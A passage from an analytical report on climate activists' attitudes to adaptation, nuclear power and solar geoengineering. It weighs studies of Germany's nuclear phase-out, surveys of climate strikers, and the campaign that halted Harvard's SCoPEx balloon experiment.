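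Al Gore was the best-known opponent of adaptation. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, he called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". By 2008 he said he had changed his mind. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." He also said that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. *Climate talk shifts from curbing CO2 to adapting* (Borenstein, 2013) reports that he wrote "I was wrong" in his 2013 book *The Future*.

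Gore's explanation doesn't really answer his earlier objection. Poor countries could need help with adaptation even if paying for it did reduce the effort to cut emissions. He may have decided that this effect was small, or that the need outweighed it. Either way, he changed a position he had committed to publicly in a book, and admitted it.

Pielke has often clashed with environmentalists, so he is not a neutral witness, but people who have clashed with them less also remember the taboo. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute recalled that "nobody talked about it" because people thought adaptation meant giving up on mitigation (interview in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*). The Glacier Trust, a charity that supports adaptation in Nepal, looked at 1,579 articles on the websites of five leading British environmental organizations and found that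 just 12, fewer than 1%, were about adaptation (*We Need To Talk About Adaptation*). The original 2019 report, by Phillips, Bridewell and Richards, openly declared the charity's interest in promoting the subject.

However, a group that doesn't mention adaptation on its website may not oppose it. According to *Why We Need to Talk About Adaptation* (Read, 2025), the RSPB, Britain's main bird conservation charity, was already adapting its work to a changing climate and publishing research on it, but did not feature this in its publicity.

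### What marchers and organizers thought

The climate strikes of September 2019 brought out far more people than any camp. *Protest for a future II* (de Moor, Uba and colleagues, 2020) describes how research teams surveyed strikers in 19 cities. To stop interviewers from choosing people who looked friendly, a colleague picked out protesters at regular intervals through the crowd, and the interviewers gave each one a link to an online questionnaire. About a quarter of the 13,000 people approached filled it in.

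Researchers asked more than 2,000 marchers in 13 cities whether the government, if it had to prioritize limited resources, should put reducing climate change first, put protecting people from floods, droughts and fires first, or treat the two equally. Equal priority was the choice of 51%, while 45% put reducing climate change first and 2% put protection first. The political scientist Joost de Moor, who analysed the answers, concludes in The Conversation's *How climate activists finally seized the issue of adaptation in 2023* that leaders who took up adaptation would find support among ordinary members.

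Marchers who regarded adaptation as surrender were unlikely to choose "equal priority", so if there was still a taboo against adaptation in 2019, about half of the marchers did not share it. Some may have chosen that answer because it was easy, however, and may never have thought about adaptation before.

Those who did put mitigation first were more hopeful about climate policy. They were also more willing to act on climate change even if this harmed economic growth or welfare, or went against the wishes of the majority, though the relationship was weak. Someone who thinks that governments can still make drastic emissions cuts should want to fund those first, because avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide reduces the damage everywhere, while a sea wall protects one town. The finding therefore need not mean that the most committed activists care least about adaptation, as critics might conclude.

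Local campaign organizers were more reluctant about adaptation than the marchers. For *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism*, De Moor (2021) interviewed 46 people, mostly activists, in Malmö, Hamburg, Antwerp, Bristol and Manchester between 2017 and 2020. He sought out groups interested in adaptation, but almost all of them concentrated on mitigation. Yet most of the activists seriously doubted that anyone could still prevent dangerous climate change. One, whose group was campaigning for zero carbon in the Bristol region by 2030, said the goal was necessary and possible but would not be met.

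Some of their reasons were practical. They had little time and few people, they knew what cutting emissions involved but not what a local group could do about adaptation, and they thought adaptation could wait. The last reason is weak for flood defences, which take years to plan and build. Other activists admitted to something closer to self-protection. An activist in Malmö said that keeping busy might be "a way of protecting myself" from the bleak figures. One in Manchester said "it might be a delusion that we're operating under", but thought it was essential for carrying on. When planning campaigns, groups seldom discussed how bad warming would get, and some Extinction Rebellion groups kept such talk for informal or therapeutic meetings.

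This is the clearest sign in any of these studies of activists avoiding unwelcome evidence. They accepted the science, and several were more pessimistic than many scientists, but they avoided asking whether their strategy still made sense. This resembles the motivated stopping that AI campaigners complain about in politicians. De Moor does not think that avoiding the question made the activists irrational. Nobody can adapt to runaway warming, so even a small chance of preventing it may be worth a lifetime's work.

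### What broke the taboo

New scientific findings alone probably did not change attitudes toward adaptation. The main scientific argument for adaptation is that past emissions will cause some further warming whatever governments do now, and that emission cuts will take decades to have a visible effect. Pielke and colleagues made this argument in 2007, but it was not new, and experts had taken adaptation seriously in the 1980s. They also pointed out that developing countries had called for more attention to adaptation in the Delhi Declaration of 2002. This call was more recent and is close to the reason that Gore gave in 2008.

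Visible damage is a more plausible explanation for the change in attitudes. Klein credited two decades of hurricanes, droughts and floods with changing people's minds. Seven months after Superstorm Sandy flooded New York in 2012, the mayor proposed spending nearly $20 billion to protect the city. A mayor in Florida told Borenstein that it helps "if you've been walloped once or twice".

But mayors have cities to protect, and activists seem to have reacted less to similar events. De Moor chose his cities partly because they were exposed to floods and heat. Activists there often cited the hot, dry summer of 2018 as proof that disruption had begun, but they kept campaigning for mitigation. In the strike survey, marchers in New York and Sydney were not significantly more likely than European marchers to favour adaptation, even though Hurricane Sandy had hit New York. This is a weak test because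 it includes only two cities outside Europe and took place a few months before Sydney's worst fires. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a campaigner who suspects that AI safety advocates also neglect adaptation, expresses doubt that a disaster achieves much without a movement ready to use it.

Disappointment with climate politics may have increased activists' interest in adaptation as much as climate damage did. A Bristol activist recalled how depressing climate campaigning had become, especially after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, and linked this to a growing interest in adaptation. In the strike survey too, people with less hope in climate policy gave adaptation more weight. They were responding to evidence about politics rather than the climate. Opponents of adaptation had argued that it would distract governments from cutting emissions, and that argument is less persuasive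 once governments have failed to cut them anyway.

The change was slow, whatever its cause. More than ten years after Gore's reversal, the Glacier Trust found that the British organizations' websites still barely mentioned adaptation. When it repeated the survey in 2025 with the Climate Majority Project, a campaign group that Read co-founded, adaptation had become a fairly central topic for all five, and Friends of the Earth had taken the government to court over its adaptation plans. Read, who co-wrote the new report, attributes the change to worsening climate impacts. That is plausible, but the report compared what the organizations published and did not test why it changed. Read also complains that mitigation still gets more attention.

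People can prefer mitigation and still be willing to discuss adaptation. Pielke, in *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, quotes the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who predicted in 2022 that adaptation would be "a disaster" and called switching to renewables the easier course. Economists and engineers can examine Dessler's claim about which option is harder.

Some activists have since begun to fight over adaptation itself. In March 2023, up to 30,000 people protested at Sainte-Soline in western France against reservoirs meant to store water for dry seasons. They argued that too much of the water would evaporate and that the rest would mainly benefit large agricultural businesses. Engineers can measure the evaporation, but people who agree on the measurements may still disagree about what would be a fair way to share the water in a drought.

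## Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors generate electricity using heat from splitting uranium atoms, without burning anything or releasing carbon dioxide. Many environmentalists have nevertheless fought them for half a century, and none of the most radical campers in Corry and Reiner's survey favoured them. Critics of the climate movement often cite this opposition. Their criticism is easier to test than most because Germany's anti-nuclear movement won, and researchers have since tried to measure the resulting harm.

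### How opposition became part of being Green

The German Greens, who became a national party in 1980, grew out of protests against reactors. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Nuclear Option* describes nuclear energy as a policy question for most German parties but an "existential" one for the Greens. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, traces the anti-nuclear movement to both left-wing criticism of capitalism and an older, conservative love of nature. The movement also attracted peace activists who opposed nuclear weapons. The industry's secrecy helped its opponents. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a cover-up at an experimental reactor in Hamm-Uentrop further damaged public trust.

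Some Greens have a personal history with the fight against nuclear power. In *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power*, a 2026 column, Jan Philipp Albrecht, co-president of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the party, recalls a playground that was off limits because of radioactive rain from Chernobyl. His parents had already taken him to demonstrations against a reactor at Kalkar. As a young activist he stood at the gates of the Brokdorf power station, and as a state energy minister he ordered its decommissioning. Someone with that past would find it painful to conclude that Brokdorf should have stayed open. That gives him a motive for biased reasoning, though it doesn't show that his conclusion is wrong.

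The Greens shared responsibility for closing Germany's reactors with other parties. Their coalition with the Social Democrats agreed on a phase-out in 2000, but Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Merkel reversed that decision. Eight reactors closed immediately, and the other nine were to follow by the end of 2022. Polls at the time found that nine out of ten Germans supported a phase-out, so most of the country shared in any failure of reasoning behind it.

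### Catastrophe and control

Some opponents object mainly to the possibility of catastrophe. A meltdown could make a whole region uninhabitable, and they think no benefit justifies that risk. This can amount to a protected value, which is difficult to uphold because almost every alternative also carries some small risk. Climate change also threatens catastrophe, so the same fear can lead people to support nuclear power. The scientist James Lovelock, an early hero of the environmental movement, argued in 2004 that nuclear power was the only green solution.

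Other opponents care more about justice and democratic control. Robert Jungk's book *The New Tyranny* (1979) warned that a state with plutonium to guard would end up spying on its own citizens. People who share this concern ask who chooses the site, who lives beside the uranium mine and who has to look after the waste. A good safety record doesn't answer these questions, though public inspections and a local right of veto might partly address them. These opponents also have to consider who would breathe the smoke if the alternative is coal.

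Control over nuclear power is still disputed in the United States. In May 2026, 13 organizations objected to a proposed federal rule on reactor safety that would let designs approved by the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense bypass reviews by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator (Beyond Nuclear and Nuclear Information and Resource Service, 2026). Eleven state attorneys general had already argued that a related policy, which exempted pilot reactors from licensing and environmental review, was illegal. An engineer could consider the designs safe and still agree with these objections.

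### Emissions and deaths

The evidence on emissions strongly favours nuclear power. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) quotes figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity: about 12 grams for nuclear power, 24 for hydropower, 48 for solar, 490 for gas and 820 for coal. These life-cycle figures include building the plant and mining the fuel. Gas therefore emits about 40 times as much as nuclear power, so opponents are wrong if they claim that uranium mining makes nuclear power as bad for the climate as gas.

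Nuclear power is also far safer than coal, which kills people through air pollution even in normal operation. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate that replacing 1,086 terawatt-hours of German nuclear electricity, about two years of the country's demand, caused 24,500 premature deaths, or about 23 per terawatt-hour.

They add that this is roughly six times the most pessimistic estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, which is not true. A sixth of 24,500 is about 4,000, which is close to a well-known United Nations projection for the most exposed groups, but some other estimates run to tens of thousands. The comparison still holds with a higher estimate. If Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, that would add less than one death per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors have generated something like 100,000 terawatt-hours.

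Neither comparison shows that closing a reactor causes deaths, because that depends on what replaces it. If wind turbines do, hardly anyone dies. The argument over Germany is therefore mostly about what replaced its reactors.

### What replaced Germany's reactors

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues wrote their report for WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, and the Anthropocene Institute. They give the highest estimate, 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide by March 2026. They assume that the reactors would have kept producing as much electricity as they did in 2010, and that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity up to 2023. They also assume that Germany, which built a lot of wind and solar power in those years, would have built just as much with the reactors running, and burned less coal.

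An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025), gave far lower estimates of 230 million tonnes and 5,800 deaths. Both papers' figures work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ in how much of the replacement fuel they attribute to the closures rather than in how deadly they estimate it to be.

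Loiacono and colleagues compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted so that its emissions from fossil fuels closely matched Germany's before 2011. Czechia made up 52% of it and the Netherlands 31%. After 2011, the real Germany emitted more than the synthetic one. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had almost closed by 2021.

A related method put the excess between 2011 and 2017 at about half a tonne per person per year. For a country of some 80 million people, that is nearly 290 million tonnes over seven years, much closer to the estimate of Pineda and colleagues than to the later estimate. The figure is still rough, because the data include fuel burned in cars and boilers, which has little to do with reactors. The two methods also give different causes, coal in one and oil in the other. A similar study by Renuart and Li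 used total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2019 and found that the gap did not close.

Even if the gap did close, the carbon dioxide emitted in the earlier years is still in the air. If Germany had kept its reactors and built the same wind farms, it would have emitted less than it actually did, and less than the synthetic Germany.

Defenders of the phase-out deny that Germany would have built as much renewable power without it. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* (2020) argues that closing reactors greatly accelerated German investment in renewables, which made them cheaper for the whole world. On this view, the phase-out did not raise emissions at all. German renewable generation did pull ahead of that of "synthetic Germany", a statistical comparison built from other countries' data, after 2011. But the government could have subsidized wind power and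 closed coal plants first, so the growth of renewables doesn't show that closing reactors was necessary. In 2014 Sigmar Gabriel, then the minister in charge of the energy transition, wrote to Sweden's prime minister that "we cannot simultaneously quit nuclear energy and coal-based power generation".

The best-known estimate of the health damage from Germany's nuclear phase-out comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who used data from 2011 to 2019. According to a summary by Loiacono and colleagues, they found that the phase-out cost society roughly €3 billion to €8 billion a year because of deaths from coal pollution, and raised carbon dioxide emissions by about 11%. *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out* (Kunz and Weigt, 2014) had found only modest effects on prices and generation in the first years, but even a modest increase in coal burning can kill many people.

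Closing a reactor has had similar effects elsewhere. Davis and Hausman found that when California's San Onofre plant shut in 2012, the state's gas plants replaced most of its output, adding about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in the first year.

The last three German reactors closed in April 2023, and this time the predicted surge in coal did not come. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* on the first anniversary reported the lowest coal use in 60 years and falling energy prices. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, said that renewables had replaced the lost nuclear output. It also reported more imports and lower demand, and the economy was in recession. Germany coped without the reactors, but these figures don't measure how much further coal use could have fallen if they had stayed open.

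The critics are right that the nuclear plant closures caused deaths and added to warming, at least in the first years, but their largest totals depend on an untestable guess about wind farms.

### The case against nuclear power now

Opponents' strongest argument today is cost. Albrecht calls nuclear power by far the most expensive way to generate electricity. He cites the energy company EnBW, which used to run reactors and now says that building new ones or restarting old ones would make no economic sense. EnBW has no obvious reason to share the Greens' feelings about nuclear power. Albrecht also cites the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, which his foundation co-publishes, as evidence that costs are still rising and that expansion has almost stopped outside China.

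*Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for Germany. Over several decades, reactors have become more expensive per kilowatt of capacity while wind and solar have become cheaper. As wind and sun supply more of the electricity, other power stations run for fewer hours, which makes it harder for a plant that cost billions to build to earn that money back. Dry summers may also leave rivers too low to cool the reactors.

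Reactors are also slow to build. Joe Romm, a former US Department of Energy official, told a meeting in Washington in June 2026 that the industry had failed to build one in less than ten years, according to ExchangeMonitor's *‘There is no nuclear renaissance going on,’ environmental groups say* (2026). An activist who would rather see the money spent on wind farms has good evidence for her position.

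The usual reply is that the price of electricity from a solar panel leaves out the cost of supplying power on a still winter night. Under the 2024 paper's plan, gas plants would fill such gaps and could later burn hydrogen made with renewable power. Germany is planning something similar. Carbon Brief's *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany* (2026) reports that the government has adopted a law to support new gas plants, which are supposed to switch to hydrogen by 2045. A fair comparison would include the cost of a whole electricity system with reactors and of one without them, but Albrecht's column compares only the cost of generation.

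He also expects radioactive waste to cost Germany around €170 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to distrust past claims that nuclear power was cheap, but a weaker reason to have closed working reactors, because Germany already had decades of waste to bury and keeping them open would have added only the cost of the extra waste.

Another objection is proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that can enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. This is a stronger argument against exporting the technology than against building another reactor in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

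War is a newer concern. Albrecht reports that missile strikes led to the evacuation of staff from nuclear plants in Ukraine and Iran, and that a drone badly damaged the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor in February 2025. Averages of past deaths are a poor measure of this danger, so they don't justify dismissing it.

Cost is a much stronger argument against new reactors than against those already running. When the energy crisis struck in 2022, the government, which included the Greens, kept Germany's last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months. *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* used models of the European electricity market to estimate that the delay cut average German electricity prices by almost €9 per megawatt-hour and the country's emissions by 3.3 million tonnes. The savings would have been smaller in a year when gas was cheap, but someone who cared only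 about cost and climate would have wanted to keep the reactors running longer.

In October 2022, Greta Thunberg told German television that it would be a mistake to close running reactors and rely on coal, but she did not call for building new ones.

The Bertelsmann Foundation reports that Green politicians still oppose nuclear power but now talk less about the environment and more about the economic benefits of the phase-out. This shift may be motivated reasoning, but solar power, which was far too expensive to run a country on when the Greens began, is now cheap. The politicians could settle this question by saying at what price, and with what arrangements for waste, they would accept a reactor.

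### What moves opinion

*Climate concerned but anti-nuclear* (Sonnberger, Ruddat and colleagues, 2021) found that people who were more concerned about climate change had a lower opinion of nuclear energy. It used a 2016 survey of 4,048 people in France, Germany, Norway and Britain, and the pattern held in each country after controlling for political orientation, age, gender and education.

The correlation was weak, however, ranging from −0.09 in Norway to −0.22 in France, so concern accounted for at most 5% of the variation in opinion. A person's country mattered far more. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.1 in Britain and 2.1 in Germany, while a one-point difference in climate concern went with a difference in rating of only 0.14 to 0.31 once the other factors were included. Norwegians, who have no nuclear power stations, disliked nuclear power about as much as Germans did.

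Other environmental values, rather than climate concern itself, may explain why people concerned about climate change have a lower opinion of nuclear power. The survey measured concern partly by asking whether people felt outraged about climate change and would greatly reduce their own energy use, and those who say yes probably hold other environmental values too. Sonnberger and colleagues also describe British focus groups that discussed nuclear power as a response to climate change. Participants didn't come to like it, but they decided that the country probably couldn't do without it. So people can accept a technology on climate grounds and still rate it badly in a survey.

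Trust is another influence. In the research that Sonnberger and colleagues review, people who trust the organizations responsible for controlling a risk tend to see greater benefits and smaller dangers. Few people can inspect a reactor themselves, so relying on the regulator's reputation is sensible. A government that weakens the regulator can therefore lose support for nuclear power, regardless of how the reactors perform.

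Telling people what scientists think about nuclear power seems to do little to change their own opinions of it. In an American experiment published in 2026, about 1,600 Democrats and Republicans guessed how many scientists, or how many members of one of the two parties, supported expanding nuclear power. They then saw the real figure, which was 65% for scientists, and guessed again. Those who learned about scientists raised their estimates more than the others did. But raising their estimates did not improve their opinions of nuclear power, and if anything, larger increases went with less favorable opinions. More conservative participants adjusted their estimates less, although conservatives generally like nuclear power more.

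Participants who learned how many people in their own party supported nuclear power tended to lower their estimates compared with the others. The researchers thought this resembled a backfire effect, in which information pushes people in the wrong direction. A simpler explanation is that many had guessed too high and corrected themselves. Every participant saw some figure, and the researchers asked for opinions of nuclear power only afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

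People can also find facts about reactors unwelcome, as liberals in Nisbet and colleagues' experiment seemed to, though they were not activists either.

### Who changed position, and who did not

Finland's Greens left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 over decisions to allow new reactors, but in 2022 their party conference voted to support nuclear power. The party must have taken its opposition seriously to give up ministries over it, so the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that such commitments are permanent.

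Greenpeace has been less willing to change its position. In 2023, young activists backed by WePlanet, including the Swedish climate striker Ia Aanstoot, asked Greenpeace to drop its legal challenge to the European Union's decision to count nuclear power as a sustainable investment. Greenpeace declined. Both sides wanted rapid cuts in emissions, and some of the critics had joined the same school strikes as Greenpeace's supporters.

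In the United States, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large environmental group, made a much smaller change. In March 2026 it filed comments supporting the transfer of the licence for Duane Arnold, a closed Iowa reactor, to a company that wants to restart it. Google has agreed to buy the electricity for its data centres. Axios' *AI power demand cracks resistance to nuclear power* (2026) quoted NRDC's president, Manish Bapna, as saying that the group had never before acted to support an individual nuclear plant.

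In *Rising Demand, Real Choices*, NRDC supports only the licence transfer for a reactor restart in Iowa. It will not take a final position until the safety reviews are over, and it says that its concerns about nuclear energy "remain unchanged". It still prefers renewables, but demand from data centres is rising quickly, coal generation in Iowa grew by 32% between 2024 and 2025, and Google rather than ordinary customers would probably pay for the restart. NRDC can support this reactor for these reasons without changing its mind about nuclear power in general, and different facts could reverse that support.

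Axios also recalled its 2017 report, in which a former NRDC leader said that the group couldn't support nuclear power because it would lose donations. Bapna responded that many people have understandable concerns about safety, which NRDC shares. The former leader's remark is one person's account, but it suggests that an organization can be closed to evidence even when its staff are not, because they know which position its donors will fund.

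*NRDC lends its support to restart closed reactor*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, calls NRDC's support for restarting Duane Arnold a "disappointing reversal" and points out that the plant has nearly the same design as the reactors that melted down at Fukushima. According to the group, US safety officials had doubts about this design in 1972 because its containment structure was too small. The group adds that a storm in 2020 cut off all the plant's outside power and wrecked its cooling towers, though it acknowledges that the backup generators worked.

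Engineers can examine these claims, and Beyond Nuclear wants them to. The group and the Sierra Club have gone to court to make the regulator consider how climate change affects the risk of severe accidents. Beyond Nuclear may be wrong about the size of the danger, but it probably wouldn't sue to have more evidence collected if it refused to think about evidence.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on science policy, said at the Washington meeting in June 2026 that he no longer trusted federal regulators to protect the public. He also rejected the claim that advanced reactors need less regulation because they are inherently safer, and said that many of the designs could be less safe. NRDC has also warned about the regulator's independence, though the two groups differ on what to do about one old reactor.

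In a US poll reported in *Environmentalists' Opinions on Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti 2026), 85% of people who "definitely" think of themselves as environmentalists favour nuclear energy, and 49% strongly favour it. The result calls for some caution because Bisconti is a pollster close to the nuclear industry. The definite environmentalists made up 19% of a sample of 1,016, or about 190 people. They included 22% of Trump voters and 21% of Harris voters, so the label is a poor guide to whether someone belongs to a green organization. The poll is better evidence that the word "environmentalist" has a broad meaning than that Greenpeace's members now support nuclear power.

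### What explains the shifts

Most of the evidence about safety and emissions was already old when German opinion moved, so it probably isn't the main reason for the change. Coal smoke was killing people long before 2022, and the IPCC published its comparison of life-cycle emissions in 2014. People may take years to absorb such findings, but that would not explain the timing.

Energy prices fit the timing much better. By 2025, 55% of Germans supported a return to nuclear energy and 36% opposed it. The Bertelsmann Foundation attributes the change largely to the energy crisis of 2022 and, since then, to a second one in 2026. It also blames the Greens' stance on nuclear power for their losses in the 2025 election, when their vote share fell from about 15% to 11.6%. That claim is less convincing, because the Greens had just spent more than three years in government and voters had many other reasons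 to punish them.

Climate urgency has played a part, mostly by changing what people compare reactors with. By 2026, NRDC already knew the climate was warming, but it now saw coal burning increase in a particular state, and a reactor that might reduce it. Lovelock and Thunberg also compared reactors with fossil fuels. When opponents compare reactors with wind farms instead, greater concern about the climate gives them another reason to object to the cost and delay.

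The evidence for a generational explanation is mixed. The young activists who confronted Greenpeace fit it, and Bisconti's definite environmentalists were also younger than average. But in the 2016 survey, Germans over 45 had a better opinion of nuclear energy than those under 25, and the French data showed much the same pattern for people over 55, but in Norway older people were more hostile. If memories of Chernobyl explained the opposition, older Germans should have been the most opposed. Opinion may have changed since 2016, and only surveys that follow people over time could separate the effects of age from those of growing up in a particular period.

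Opponents offer money as another explanation for the rise in American support. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *Glowing Reviews* (2026) argues that a small network of wealthy people and organizations with ties to the industry has driven the increase since a 2014 meeting in Silicon Valley. Venture capital investment in nuclear energy grew from about $15 million a year in 2015–2017 to more than $1 billion in 2022, so some people stood to gain from a change in public opinion.

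Paid persuasion may well have helped, but it doesn't easily explain why German opinion shifted during an energy crisis. The life-cycle figures come from the IPCC, whose climate science the same activists have defended for years.

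## Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. Nobody has done it on a scale that would affect the climate, so most of the dispute is about research. People who oppose a nuclear reactor can look up decades of accident records, but solar geoengineering has no comparable record, and its opponents may be trying to stop the experiments that would produce one.

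### How it would work

The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide or another material into the stratosphere, where it would form a thin reflective haze. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so.

The haze would not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to acidify. Scientists are also unsure how years of spraying would affect the ozone layer and regional rainfall.

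Another danger is that someone might stop the flights. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a war ended the flights while the haze was keeping the planet 1°C cooler, most of that degree would return within about a decade, several times as fast as the world is warming now. Researchers call this termination shock. Its size depends on how much warming the haze was offsetting, and another country could prevent most of it by restarting the flights within a few months.

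### The cancelled Harvard experiment

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was one of the first proposals to study such particles outdoors. The Harvard scientists David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to release a small amount of material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how it behaved. They first intended to do this in the United States. Protests by Indigenous people ended that plan, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), a letter from Indigenous representatives. The protesters had said the test would violate the "sacred relationship between Mother Earth and Father Sky".

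The team then chose Kiruna in northern Sweden, which is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people. The first flight, planned for June 2021, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles, The Harvard Crimson reported. The Saami Council, which represents Saami in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, learned of it in an email from other Indigenous activists. In February 2021 the Council and several Swedish environmental groups demanded that the organizers cancel the flight. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. A month later the Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, called off the flight in agreement with Harvard.

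The Council then asked Harvard to end the whole project, and Greta Thunberg was among those who praised the request, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering?* The researchers had suspended work by August 2023, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, announced this for Harvard without giving a reason. Keutsch said that it was time for "other innovative research avenues" and that he had learned lessons about governance and engagement, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The opposition clearly stopped the Swedish flight, but it is less certain how much it contributed to the final decision three years later.

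Åsa Larsson Blind, the Council's vice-president, later explained the objection in C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022). She objected that the experiment would help to develop a technology that left the causes of climate change alone and did not respect the Earth. She had not understood the test to threaten the local environment, and said "that was not the reason" for opposing it. Asked whether she would accept such an experiment under any conditions, she named none, but she offered some questions to ask about any technology, such as whether it helps people to live within the Earth's limits.

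So evidence that the balloon was harmless would not have changed the Council's position. The letter to Harvard does claim that experiments in the Arctic could disrupt the monsoons and endanger food and water for two billion people, which evidence contradicts. Climate models find such effects for large, sustained releases, and a research balloon would have released a couple of kilograms at most. But the main objection does not depend on this claim.

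It is less clear whether anything else could have changed the Council's position. The signatories rejected the technology "in any ecosystems anywhere", which sounds absolute. But they also wrote that a global conversation had to come before anyone approved a test, and Larsson Blind wants Indigenous peoples to participate fully in it. Because they want a say in the decision, they may not have ruled out the technology completely.

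### The campaigns for a ban and for non-use

The Hands Off Mother Earth (HOME) Alliance brings together Indigenous, environmental and human rights groups. Its *Manifesto Against Geoengineering* (2025) demands an immediate ban on the use of solar and ocean-based methods and on outdoor experiments with them. It also calls on governments to stop funding outdoor research, but does not ask for a ban on computer modelling. Its definition of geoengineering includes several ways of removing carbon from the air, such as biochar, a charcoal that farmers can add to soil.

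A group of academics is campaigning for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed the campaign's open letter by January 2026. HOME also supports the agreement and wants it to rule out outdoor experiments, patents and public funding as well as deployment.

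Some governments also oppose solar geoengineering. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Baja California. African environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism that August. In February 2024, Switzerland proposed a resolution on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly. ETC Group, which opposes geoengineering, credits African countries with blocking a text there that could have made the technology seem legitimate. In July 2025, African environment ministers declared their "full rejection" of any attempt to promote solar geoengineering as a climate solution (ETC Group, 2025).

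These positions differ in how open they are to new evidence. The European Parliament called for a non-use agreement "in the absence of evidence of its safety and a full global consensus", according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies*. In principle, the Parliament could drop this demand if both appeared. HOME writes that the Earth's integrity and rights "must not be violated" by geoengineering, and attaches no condition.

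Campaigners also have a practical reason to hurry, because a ban is easier to win before an industry exists to fight it. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Solar geoengineering for profit* recounts an October 2025 Politico report that investors would put $60 million into Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American solar geoengineering company.

### Eight reasons for opposition

*Why oppose solar geoengineering?* (Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight reasons for opposing the technology, drawn from policy documents, civil society declarations and academic statements. The table adds this report's own judgement of how far research could answer each one.

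| Reason | Could research answer it? |
|---|---|
| The risks are large and uncertain | Largely, though some effects would show only at full scale |
| It would delay emission cuts | Partly, by studying how voters, companies and governments respond |
| Nobody could govern it | Partly, from the record of other long-lasting agreements |
| It would entrench unjust power | Partly, by showing who pays and who decides, but not what is fair |
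| It would probably break international law | Lawyers can establish what the law is, but not what it should be |
| It ignores the root causes | Hardly, because supporters agree that it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air |
| It is technological hubris | Only where this means a forecast that engineers will make mistakes |
| It violates the Earth's integrity | No |

Even the first reason is hard to settle. HOME argues that nobody can test solar geoengineering without in effect deploying it, since only a large, long programme would reveal its effects on the climate. This is a good argument about rainfall, which varies so much from year to year that a small programme's effect would be undetectable. It is weaker against studying how particles behave in the stratosphere, which a balloon can help to measure.

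The 2010 moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity is not legally binding, and it makes an exception for small-scale research in controlled settings. HOME therefore overstates its force in saying that it prohibits deployment. Governments could also change the law, so anyone who relies on the legal objection needs a further reason why governments shouldn't change it.

The complaint about root causes is different because both sides agree that solar geoengineering wouldn't remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming. Insulin doesn't cure diabetes either, but few people think that is a reason not to take it. Opponents would reply that oil companies still make money by worsening the problem, while patients on insulin don't. To answer them, supporters would have to show that emissions cuts would continue, and more research on aerosols can't show that.

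### The Earth's integrity

The objection that geoengineering violates the Earth's integrity comes closest to a sacred value, because a community upholds it and its members do not offer to trade it for a large enough benefit. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, civil society groups emphasize this objection more than governments or academics do.

Someone who holds this value can accept every finding about ozone and rainfall. A critic could object that greenhouse gases have already violated the Earth's integrity, so anyone who cares about it should want to know which course would do less damage. Larsson Blind's interviewer made a similar point, saying that scientists were trying to find out whether a cooler world with the technology would suffer less than a hotter one without it. She replied that researchers should fill gaps in knowledge, but that the global community must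 discuss which knowledge it wants to use.

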